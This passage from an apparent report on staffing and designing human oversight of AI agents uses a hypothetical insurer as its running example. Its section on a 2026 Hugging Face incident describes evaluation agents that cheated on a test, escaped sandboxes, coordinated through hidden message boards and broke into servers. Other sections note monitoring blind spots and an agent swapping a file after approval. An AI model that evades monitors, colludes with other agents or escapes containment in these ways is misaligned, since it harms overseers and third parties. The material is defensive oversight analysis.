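The dashboard also covers outside agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, but only after someone sets up the connection. An agent that a developer runs without this connection would presumably not appear, although unapproved agents are one problem GitLab wants the dashboard to solve. Data from Cursor and Codex sessions arrives every 30 minutes, which is soon enough for a compliance officer but too late for a steward trying to stop an action.

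GitLab does not describe any way to measure harm, catch rate, alert precision or review time. An insurer with a similar product could see who ran an agent and what the agent touched, but would need other software to find out whether its checks worked.

*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes a research prototype that is closer to the claims manager's screen. Its charts show how agents run, what stage they have reached, and how often people intervene. A user can select a chart and ask a language model to explain the trend. The intervention charts could help the insurer find the kinds of claims that agents handle badly.

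A chart of how often stewards intervene does not show whether the interventions were right or which harmful actions nobody noticed. This matters because Cheng and colleagues want the dashboard to inform decisions about giving agents more autonomy. Interventions may become rarer because the agents have improved or because the stewards have stopped paying attention, and the chart would look the same either way. Seeded tests can distinguish between these two explanations.

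Another risk is that the language model could produce a plausible but wrong explanation for a trend, so each explanation at the insurer should link to the log entries behind it. Cheng and colleagues report no test of the dashboard or its explanations. A follow-up paper, *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026), states that its example, an agent that answers customers' emails, is an illustration and not an evaluation or a real deployment.

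### How accurate numbers can mislead

Dashboards tend to show mostly activity counts because activity is easy to count. But "10,000 claims processed" would look equally good on a day when the agents refused a hundred valid claims. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. The insurer can get closer to measuring that by showing how many refusals it had to overturn and how much money went to the wrong accounts. Activity counts are still somewhat useful as warnings. If one agent suddenly makes ten times its usual number of tool calls, someone should investigate.

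Other measures stop working once people's pay or reputation depends on them. If the insurer rewards a low median review time, stewards can leave the hard cases until the evening. The validator's owner can raise alert precision by flagging only the most obvious violations, or raise the catch rate by writing easier tests. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

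The insurer can make the measures harder to game by displaying them in pairs. Flagging only obvious cases raises precision but lowers the catch rate, and postponing hard cases lowers the median time but lengthens the slowest 5%. Someone other than the validator's owner should write the seeded tests and replace them regularly.

Averages can mislead even when nobody is gaming them. Suppose 40 of the 50 seeded tests involve bad payments and ten involve wrongful refusals. If the validator catches 38 of the bad payments and two of the refusals, its overall catch rate is 80%, but it catches 95% of the bad payments and only 20% of the refusals. It therefore gives little protection to a policyholder whose valid claim is refused. Ten tests are very few, but even the upper end of the confidence interval for refusals is only about 51%.

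OpenAI found a similar pattern when it investigated the training of the model most responsible for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. During one training run, the overall rate at which agents communicated without permission stayed roughly constant, while the more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. A chart of the overall rate would not have shown this increase, so the insurer should break down its measures by severity as well as by type of action.

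If the connection to the validator fails, a carelessly designed dashboard will show zero alerts, which can look like good news. The dashboard should show when each number was last updated and raise an alert when a connection fails.

### When the total is wrong

A wrong denominator is harder to notice, because the actions that would reveal it are missing from the dashboard. Suppose the insurer's agents take 100,000 actions a day, but its software counts only 98,000. The validator examines 99.9% of the counted actions, but 40 of the day's 50 harmful actions are among the 2,000 that the software missed.

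| | According to the dashboard | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 98,000 | 100,000 |
| Actions examined | 97,902 | 97,902 |
| Coverage | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| Harmful actions | About 10 | 50 |
| Harmful actions caught | 8 | 8 |
| Share of harmful actions caught | 80% | 16% |

The validator catches 80% of the harmful actions it checks, the same rate as in testing. But it checks only ten of the 50 harmful actions, so it catches eight and misses 42. The insurer divides eight by 80% and wrongly concludes that there were ten harmful actions in total and that the validator missed two.

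Harm could easily cluster like this, because uncounted actions are often unusual. They may come from a new agent, a tool someone connected for a single project, or an agent that bypassed the normal route. According to IT Brief Australia, the traffic that OpenAI's monitoring of coding agents did not cover in March 2026 came mainly from bespoke or local setups.

The total therefore has to come from outside the validator's own software. The insurer can count payments from its bank statement, emails from the mail server, and agents from the login system. This works for actions that leave such a record, so it is better at finding missing payments than missing searches.

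A correct total doesn't help if software miscategorizes the actions. Charnock and colleagues describe a flaw at Anthropic in which changing one setting caused the company's systems to misclassify traffic from its internal agents, so that traffic was much less likely to be monitored. To look for such gaps, the insurer could start a harmless test agent outside the normal route and check whether it appears on the dashboard.

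### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's March 2026 figure of 99.9% coverage for coding work may well have been accurate, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face four months later were doing a different kind of task.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it relied on sandboxes to keep the agents off the internet. The agents could still reach Artifactory, a service on OpenAI's network that supplied them with software packages. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the trouble to training runs in May.

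| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file | No alert reported |
| 26 May | Used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet | Around this time, one team saw an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory and scanned the internal network | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run did not have to stop |
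| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Responders found the intrusion and rebuilt the service; the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–10 July | Got back onto the internet, built a new message board and found 14 working Hugging Face logins | No alert reported |
| 11–13 July | Ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories | No alert reported |
| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research network | An alert on 19 July led to an investigation, which connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

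About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Redwood Research, one of two outside organisations that investigated it. They were trying to cheat by finding the test's solutions. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A dashboard that separated agents stuck on a task from the rest might have shown where to look. The insurer's dashboard could similarly separate out claims on which an agent has taken far more steps than usual.

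Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. The agents' activity inside OpenAI triggered OpenAI's own alert eight days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these evaluations, though they covered many of its main training runs and most internal use of coding agents. Auto-review, which checks risky actions in OpenAI's coding product, was not running either. OpenAI later ran it on some of the agents' records and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.

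OpenAI has since changed its rules to require chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models of Astra's class, the requirement extends to every use with tools. The activity against which coverage is measured is now meant to depend on what agents can do rather than on whether their task counts as coding.

OpenAI is also adding automated probes that regularly test its controls, and tripwires that raise an alert if an agent touches them. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is building software that can halt every evaluation of a given kind at once.

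OpenAI believes that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI already knew what had happened and had used that knowledge to make the monitors in its investigation better at detecting this kind of behaviour. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, adds that detecting misbehaviour in one agent's record is different from raising useful alerts across millions of records.

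An earlier alert might not have been enough either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI overlooked or did not act on. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to the right test but still let the run continue. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered, although another team had seen some of that communication in May.

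The May observation, the June alert and the July outage all involved Artifactory, and someone who saw them on one screen might have stopped the tests. The insurer's dashboard should therefore group alerts by agent and tool, even when different teams receive them. If a steward lets an agent continue after a serious alert, the dashboard should record the steward's name and reason and show them with the next alert about the same agent or tool.

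## Staffing review with human stewards

A dashboard can show the policy's date next to the storm's date, but the insurer's steward still has to notice that they don't match and reject the letter. Stewards can do this only if they have competence, information, time and the authority to refuse, and if refusing does not hurt them.

### What a steward needs

A competent steward could have settled the claim without an agent. Someone who has never worked with roof policies cannot tell an unusual exclusion from an obsolete one, and a short briefing will not teach them to. Johann Laux, who studies human oversight at the Oxford Internet Institute, describes a company that hands its overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors and ticks the box for "instructed". The company would have to test the overseer afterwards to know whether the instructions worked, which Laux concedes is slow and expensive.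 The insurer could give each new steward fifty old claims, ten of them with known mistakes, and let the steward work alone only after they have found at least eight of those ten.

The steward also needs more than the action itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an agent's action may be somewhere else, as the policy's date was in the refused roof claim. Looking for it takes longer than the forty seconds the steward spent.

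Authority means a steward can reject a payment or a letter without asking the claims manager, who wants claims settled quickly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also proposes that no one who benefits from an approval should be a steward, and that targets rewarding output over scrutiny should be dropped.

When a steward stops a valid payment, the policyholder complains and the manager hears about it the same day, but often nobody finds out when a steward lets a harmful action through. This makes approving safer for the steward's career, even if no rule penalizes stopping an action. The insurer can correct this by counting both needless stops and the harms that stewards miss in seeded tests, and by accepting that some needless stops are part of the job.

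### Why good reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with a suggested rating from an AI system. The researchers had made the suggestion wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating in 79.7% of cases when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

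Other experiments found much less automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts examined tissue samples and gave their own estimate before they saw the AI's. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. Many of the 560 involved correct advice, so the rate among those with wrong advice was higher. Time pressure made these mistakes larger but not more frequent. The two tasks differ too much to prove that judging first reduced the bias. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for it was weaker where experts did something close to their real work, which is mildly encouraging for an insurer whose stewards are former claims handlers.

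Small details of the review screen can also affect how many errors stewards correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. If approving a claim takes one click and rejecting it takes a written report, the insurer is encouraging its stewards to approve.

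In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth measured how vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare, fades over time. His participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and had to report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. Laux gives an example from 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was streaming a television show. He doesn't excuse the driver, but asks why anyone designed such a boring job.

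Reviewing the insurer's alerts is less monotonous than watching Mackworth's dial. About 42% of the alerts that remain after two stages of automated checks concern real harm, so a steward sees a real case roughly every half-hour. Stewards also check samples of unflagged actions, which will bore them because almost all of those actions are fine.

Approval fatigue comes from being asked too often. In the Anthropic study in which paid testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, they blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had little to lose, since it wasn't their own code, but real users of Claude Code also approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are harmless, so a high approval rate is partly correct. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, which suggests that they do look closely when a question seems worth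 it.

Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure, so frequent approvals may reflect habit more than trust. Many people eventually turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed every action in advance. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

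Skill fades more slowly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the drop. A steward who only reviews agents' claims could similarly lose the ability to determine whether they are true, and a new employee might never acquire it.

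### How developers oversee their agents

Most of what researchers know about daily oversight of agents comes from programmers. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (June 2026). The developers set limits before a task, planned it with the agent, and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched the agent run. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative, and the others mostly skimmed it.

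The researchers suspect this is because developers had cut their work into pieces that an agent could finish quickly, so looking at the result seemed enough. The developers did not give this reason themselves. Watching also had limited value, because agents confidently gave wrong reasons for what they did, and an agent that had gone off track often could not be steered back. Developers then stopped it, rewrote the request and started again. The warning sign they used most was a crude one, an unusually long run or conversation.

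The developers took four shortcuts when they reviewed results. They treated the agent's plan as a description of what it had done, accepted passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. These shortcuts would all be dangerous at the insurer too.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025. Agents now run for much longer, so the developers' reason for not watching them may no longer apply, though the habit may remain. The insurer can cautiously conclude that it should not count on anyone watching a live stream of actions and should bring specific cases to the steward instead.

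Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 developers at work and then analysed 102 Reddit discussions from May to August 2026. Some of the observed developers treated waiting as a separate stage of the job, in which they turned to another agent or to YouTube. The Reddit discussions show how developers divide review between themselves and agents:

- They delegate some of it entirely. One developer had models from several companies audit each other's work. Another ran separate checks for security, missing tests and needless complexity, because a single check for everything gave vague advice.
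- They share some of it. Agents remove the obvious mistakes over several rounds, and a person reads what remains. One developer's relay between two agents freezes and alerts him if anything odd happens.
- They keep some of it. One developer periodically rewrote a risky piece of code without the agent to keep "the map in my head".

The insurer's two-stage validator followed by a steward is an example of shared review. The habit the insurer would be most likely to neglect is keeping some work back for people, since settling a few claims by hand looks like a waste of time until the agents fail. Park and colleagues did not test whether any arrangement catches more mistakes, and people who write long posts about their setups probably like them, which may bias their accounts.

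A controlled experiment gives less reason for confidence. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes a hidden defect and sometimes a visible failure. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem or misread evidence that revealed it. Wrongful refusals are hidden defects of this kind. A steward would expose the mistake by checking whether the policy was in force on the day of the storm, rather than making a generic check of whether the letter looks right.

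### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues conclude more generally in their August 2026 paper that overseeing agents damages the abilities that oversight depends on. They build on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, but the operator still has to take over in the rare, difficult cases that need the most skill. A person overseeing an agent also has to pursue the original task, approve steps, follow a long stream of text and foresee consequences, while companies judge the agent mainly by speed and completed tasks.

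They also describe a possible feedback loop through training:

tired reviewer approves fluent summaries → developer counts approvals as success → training favours fluent, reassuring output → next reviewer looks even less closely

This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever a developer wants people to approve carefully but measures only whether they approve. In a worse version, a model learns which mistakes people tend to overlook and makes those instead.

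This is a position paper with no experiment, and its evidence does not fully support its boldest claim. Much of that evidence concerns people who use AI for tasks such as writing essays, rather than people whose job is to supervise it. The feedback loop is plausible but has not been observed. At the insurer, it would require the vendor to train on stewards' decisions. The contract can forbid such training or limit it to decisions that a second person has checked.

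Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They propose six kinds of remedy: making reviewers think before they approve, reserving their attention for decisions that need it, measuring how well they review, training them, limiting their hours, and choosing people with the right skills and incentives. They want organisations to combine several of these, partly because breaks, rotation and planted errors still work when reviewers are too tired to recognise their own fatigue. They acknowledge that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may start aiming for good scores instead of good reviews.

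### How many stewards the insurer needs

The insurer's two-stage validator sends stewards 86 alerts a day. At ten minutes each, these take 14.3 hours, or 72% of the 20 hours that two stewards have in a ten-hour shift. Alerts arrive at uneven intervals, so the remaining 28% may not be enough slack.

Suppose each steward has a separate queue. Each receives 4.3 alerts an hour and can review six:

average time from alert to decision = 1 ÷ (service rate − arrival rate) = 1 ÷ (6 − 4.3) ≈ 0.59 hours, or 35 minutes

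Ten of those minutes are the review itself, and the rest is waiting. If alerts rise by a third, each steward receives 5.73 an hour, and the average time becomes 1 ÷ 0.267, or 3 hours 45 minutes, which is more than six times as long.

Stewards who share one queue do better, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, uses the standard formula for that case. Applied to the insurer, it gives these results:

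| Alerts a day | Stewards | Time busy | Average time, separate queues | Average time, shared queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 | 2 | 72% | 35 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 115 | 2 | 96% | 3 hours 45 minutes | 1 hour 55 minutes |
| 115 | 3 | 64% | 28 minutes | 14 minutes |

The calculations assume that alerts arrive randomly and independently at a steady average rate, that review times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of ten minutes, and that stewards take alerts in order without breaks. They count only working hours and carry unfinished alerts over to the next morning. The figures for stewards who are busy 96% of the time are long-run averages that would take weeks to reach, so delays would be shorter on a single bad day that started with an empty queue. Otherwise, real delays would be longer than calculated, because one faulty version of an agent can set off dozens of alerts at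 once and stewards take breaks.

The insurer therefore has to choose the number of stewards and the sensitivity of the validator together. If there are more alerts than the stewards can handle, the insurer's options under *SARC* are to add people, escalate fewer cases, or block the action by default. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer in advance and pausing low-priority agents when that load is exceeded. With a limit of 80%, the insurer's two stewards could handle 96 alerts a day.

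Adding staff helps only if the new people can do the hardest part of the work. *Queue & AI* (2026) measures capacity by the few people who can judge difficult cases, not by headcount. For example, if only one steward understands disputed exclusions, two new trainees will not shorten her queue.

The choice of agent also affects staffing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when they worked alone. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A buyer who compared only accuracy would not see that the first system needs about a third more review, which would be enough to push the insurer's two stewards close to their limit.

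### Which remedies have evidence behind them

| Remedy | State of the evidence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Steward judges before seeing the validator's verdict | Tested in laboratory experiments, not with agents' reviewers | Slower, and people dislike it |
| Seeded tests | Tested as a way to measure attention, not as a way to improve it | Stewards may learn to recognise them |
| Rotation and breaks | Proposed for overseers of agents; older research on vigilance supports it | Requires more qualified people |
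| Samples of unflagged actions | Proposed | Purely random samples find very little |
| Fewer but richer cases | Fewer prompts failed in one experiment; richer cases are a proposal | Each case takes longer |

The strongest evidence supports independent judgement. In *To Trust or to Think?* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues gave 199 people a nutrition task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Designs that made people think first, for example by deciding before they saw the suggestion, reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants liked the most effective designs least. At the insurer, a steward who receives an alert already knows that a validator objected. The screen could hide the reason until the steward has written down a decision, and mix in unflagged cases so that an alert no longer implies a mistake.

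The Anthropic experiment was itself a seeded test, and it measured attention well, but whether such tests keep stewards alert is a separate question. Airports project images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage partly to keep screeners alert, but screeners look for a familiar set of objects, while an agent can go wrong in ways that no test has staged.

A small random sample of unflagged actions will rarely include a harmful one. Of the nearly 100,000 actions the validator does not flag each day, 14 are harmful, so a steward who checked 20 a day at random would find a harmful one about once a year. If those 14 were all among 2,000 payments and refusals, 20 daily checks limited to that group would find one about every week. The insurer should concentrate its samples there and keep a few random ones to catch unexpected harm elsewhere.

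Reducing the number of approval prompts doesn't help by itself. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared ways of supervising an agent in a study of 113 people with no software background. Each person oversaw the same 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some approved each action separately. Others first set standing rules (allow, ask or never) for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. About 60% of the excessive actions went through under standing rules, compared with about 40% under separate approval. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, but they mostly approved the actions when asked.

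Yan's participants got fewer questions but no better evidence, so the experiment doesn't test cases with better evidence. It does show that asking a person can be a way of postponing a decision. The insurer should decide whatever it can by rule and send the rest to the steward with the policy, the estimate and the specific doubt attached.

These remedies also need staff. Ten seeded tests and 20 samples a day, at ten minutes each, add five hours of work. Two stewards handling 86 alerts would then be busy 97% of the time, so the insurer needs a third steward even if the number of alerts never rises.

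### The case against requiring human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and concludes that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. Green argues that these policies can do harm because they let an agency buy a flawed algorithm, assign an employee to oversee it and call it safe, while the agency and the vendor escape responsibility for the results. He wants agencies to show that using an algorithm is appropriate at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves its use.

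According to Laux, this false security can arise because people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, and that trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective. He calls for oversight that researchers have tested rather than for removing oversight. Green would also allow human oversight that is supported by evidence. They differ mainly on whether to start with the overseer or with the decision to use the system.

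Another reply, from Mitchell and colleagues, is that nobody can test every sequence of actions an agent might take, so someone has to supervise it while it runs. That is a good argument for stewards, but it doesn't answer Green, who could say that a system nobody can test or supervise properly should not run.

Ali Shah of the consulting firm Accenture, speaking alongside Laux, expects AI tools to make human oversight workable. He describes an insurance client that uses independent AI systems to check its claims agents and direct staff to the riskier cases. He says non-native English speakers got help faster as customers, but he gives no error rates, and Accenture sells this kind of advice. Laux agrees that people need help to keep up with agents, but compares the result to a hall of mirrors, with technology on every side.

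The insurer can respond to Green's objection by estimating how many harmful actions its stewards prevent. Validators send them 36 of the day's 50 harmful actions. If stewards recognise 80% of these in time, about 21 harmful actions still take effect each day. If they do no better than Anthropic's testers, about 45 take effect. In both cases, the insurer could truthfully tell policyholders that a person reviews every flagged refusal. It should therefore measure how often its stewards stop harmful actions before it makes that promise, and use the result to decide whether to run the agents.

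## Approving, escalating and stopping agent actions

The insurer's stewards can review about a hundred actions a day, so the insurer has to choose which actions wait for their review. It also has to decide who takes over when a steward doesn't answer, and how to stop an agent that has already gone wrong.

### Sorting actions into four tiers

An action can be automatic, reviewed afterwards, approved beforehand or forbidden. The insurer can assign each type of action to a tier by asking how much harm it could do, whether anyone can undo it, and how soon the harm becomes final.

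| Tier | Actions that belong there | Examples at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Little harm, easy to undo | Opening a current policy, saving a draft |
| Reviewed afterwards | Moderate harm that a steward can still stop or undo in time | A €3,000 payment waiting for the five o'clock batch |
| Approved beforehand | Serious harm, or harm that is final before anyone could react | Refusing a claim, emailing medical details, making a large instant transfer |
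| Forbidden | Harm that nobody could repair or that a reviewer could not judge, and anything outside the agent's purpose | Deleting claims records, changing its own permissions, settling injury claims |

Validators still check automatic actions, but no person has to look at each one.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses three similar tiers. It classes sending an email as a recoverable action, which an agent may take as long as it notifies the user. That would suit the insurer only if its mail server held letters for a while before sending them.

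An action's tier can depend on the environment in which the agent takes it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design in which agents that manage computer infrastructure can delete things in a development environment with a person's approval, but never in the live system. The insurer could similarly set stricter rules for real claims than for test claims.

Software should apply the rules that forbid actions first, then those that allow them, and send everything else to a person, as *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends. Suppose agents may order payments under €3,000 but may never pay an account that someone changed that morning. If the software checked the permission first, it would approve a €2,000 payment to a changed account. An action that uses a new, unclassified tool would also go to a steward instead of running by default.

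*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* would relax approval requirements as agents prove reliable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests considering automatic approval for actions that users always approve, but seeded tests are better evidence of reliability because tired reviewers approve almost everything. Jarmak would widen an agent's authority one type of action at a time, using only evidence about that type, so a thousand correct payments would not show that an agent can be trusted to refuse claims.

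### When approval is worth its cost

A simple rule helps to decide which actions need approval beforehand:

chance of harm × loss × chance the reviewer catches it > cost of review

Suppose the chance of harm is 0.05%, the insurer's average across all actions, and stewards catch 60% of harmful actions. A review costs €5, for ten minutes of a steward's time at €30 an hour. Reviewing a €2,000 payment then prevents an average loss of €0.60, which is less than the review costs. Reviewing a €50,000 payment for a house fire prevents an average loss of €15. A review saves more than it costs when the payment is above about €16,700.

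This result depends heavily on the 0.05% chance of harm, which is an average over all actions, including opening a document. If the day's 50 harmful actions were all among 2,000 payments and refusals, the chance of harm for those would be 2.5%, and reviewing the €2,000 payment would prevent a loss of €30 on average. For an alert that has passed both stages of the validator, the chance is about 42%, so a review pays for itself when more than €20 is at stake. The insurer should therefore estimate the chance of harm separately for each type of action, and again once a validator has flagged an action.

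The rule also leaves out several things:

- **Other people's losses.** Wrongly refusing an €8,000 claim saves the insurer money. If it counts only its own losses, it will never review a refusal. Leaked medical details have no obvious price at all, so some approvals have to be required whatever the calculation says.
- **Later chances to stop the harm.** If a steward could still cancel the €50,000 payment before the evening batch, approval beforehand prevents much less than €15 of loss.
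- **Bad reviewers.** If stewards caught only 13.6% of harmful actions, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, reviewing the €50,000 payment would prevent a loss of only €3.40. The rule would then say to skip the review, when the insurer should probably improve it or forbid the action.
- **Mistakes that spread.** An agent may reuse another agent's wrong repair estimate, so one unreviewed mistake leads to more.

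*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this last effect in a formula. Let *a* be the share of actions that run without review, *c* the cost of reviewing one action, and *h* the expected harm from an unreviewed one:

average cost per action = (1 − a) × c + a × h × (1 + βa)

Here β measures how strongly mistakes spread. If β is zero, the cheapest policy is to review every action if *h* is greater than *c*, and none otherwise. If mistakes spread and *h* is less than *c*, the cheapest policy can be to review only some actions, leaving a share of (*c* − *h*) ÷ (2β*h*) unreviewed. In one example, the harm is a third of the cost of review, and the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of actions.

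The insurer could not review 20,000 actions a day, and the formula assumes that all actions are equally risky and that every review works. But the formula shows how judging each action separately can allow too much risk in total. A single payment may be too small to justify a review, even when a hundred payments based on the same wrong estimate would justify one.

### Why the proposer should not authorise

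*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) separates an agent's ability to start an operation from the organisation's authority to approve it. An agent that has swapped two digits in a payment may well miss the mistake when asked to confirm the payment. If a fraudulent invoice has tricked the agent into paying, the same trick can make it approve the payment.

Accountants call this principle separation of duties. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (September 2026), Jing measured how well it works for agents that can run commands and change files. In the study, one component plans an action, and a fixed set of rules allows it, refuses it or sends it to a person. Another component carries out permitted actions, and an auditor reviews the log. The agent cannot change the rules or the log.

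Jing tested eight versions on up to 313 cases, including ordinary tasks and dangerous commands in disguise. Four of them show the trade-off:

| Version | Disguised attacks allowed | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules that read the command's text | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The last large improvement came from the sandbox, which also caused all the refusals of harmless tasks. The rules allowed agents to write to a temporary folder, but the sandbox blocked it. The insurer would have the same problem if a steward approved a €9,000 payment and the bank rejected it because of a €5,000 limit nobody had mentioned.

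An early version had a more serious flaw. It approved the description of an action, so an agent could get approval, swap the file and run something else. In two of seven tests, this deleted a decoy file that Jing had planted. Jing then tied each approval to the exact content that would run and made it valid only once. At the insurer, approval to pay €4,600 to one account should not work for €6,400, for another account or for a second payment. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* also makes approvals expire.

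Running the system exposed four faults that the design review had missed. One blocked some valid actions, which looked like extra caution. Another lost 31% of log entries when eight processes wrote at once, so it is worth testing for at a company with 200 agents.

Jing also tried instructing three language models to ask for approval before doing anything dangerous. They let 94.7% of the disguised attacks through. But this figure counts a request for confirmation as letting the attack through, assuming that an agent might approve its own request, so the instruction would work better if a person answered.

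These results come from one author and one Windows computer, and the 7.7% comes partly from a model of the sandbox. When Jing ran attacks against the real sandbox, a similar share succeeded (five of 66), but they were not the five the model had predicted. Jing also did not test agents that help each other, but cites an industry warning that agents can get around separation of duties by approving one another's requests. The insurer's payment agent should therefore never be able to choose, create or instruct its own approver.

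### An escalation ladder

A request for approval needs a deadline and someone to take over when it passes. The time limits below are invented.

| Who decides | Time limit | Possible decisions | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator | 5 seconds | Pass, hold or flag the action | The action waits for a steward |
| Steward on duty | 30 minutes, or half the time left to stop the action if that is shorter | Approve, reject or reverse the action, or stop the agent | The action stays on hold and the owner gets an alert |
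| Owner or deputy | 30 minutes | Restrict or restart the agent | All agents of that type pause |
| Board member on call | 4 hours | Keep the agents paused or allow a limited restart | The agents stay paused and people handle urgent claims |

An unanswered request should never count as approved, or actions would go ahead unreviewed on the busiest days. In Jing's system, an unanswered request counts as denied, and the log does not attribute the denial to any person. Leaving it unattributed also matters for the insurer's dashboard, where a missed deadline would otherwise look like a steward's decision.

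Waiting can also do harm. A family whose house has flooded may need a hotel that night. For such claims, the agent could by default make a €300 emergency payment, within its existing limits, and call a human claims handler.

Some problems should reach a person even if no single action looks serious. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* uses circuit breakers, which stop an agent after repeated refusals, repeated failed repairs, or a change that does not improve the problem it targets. The paper describes runaway loops as the most likely harm in practice because they need no attacker. At the insurer, two blocked payments on the same claim could pause the agent before it finds an amount that passes.

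### What a delay costs

Agents keep working while an alert waits for review. OpenAI reported a review time of 30 minutes for serious alerts about its coding agents. In that time, one of the insurer's agents takes 25 actions, so a faulty update shared by all 200 agents would affect 5,000 actions. If the update made one action in a hundred harmful, the agents would do as much harm in half an hour as they do in a normal day. If the steward missed the deadline and the owner took another 30 minutes, the fault would affect 10,000 actions.

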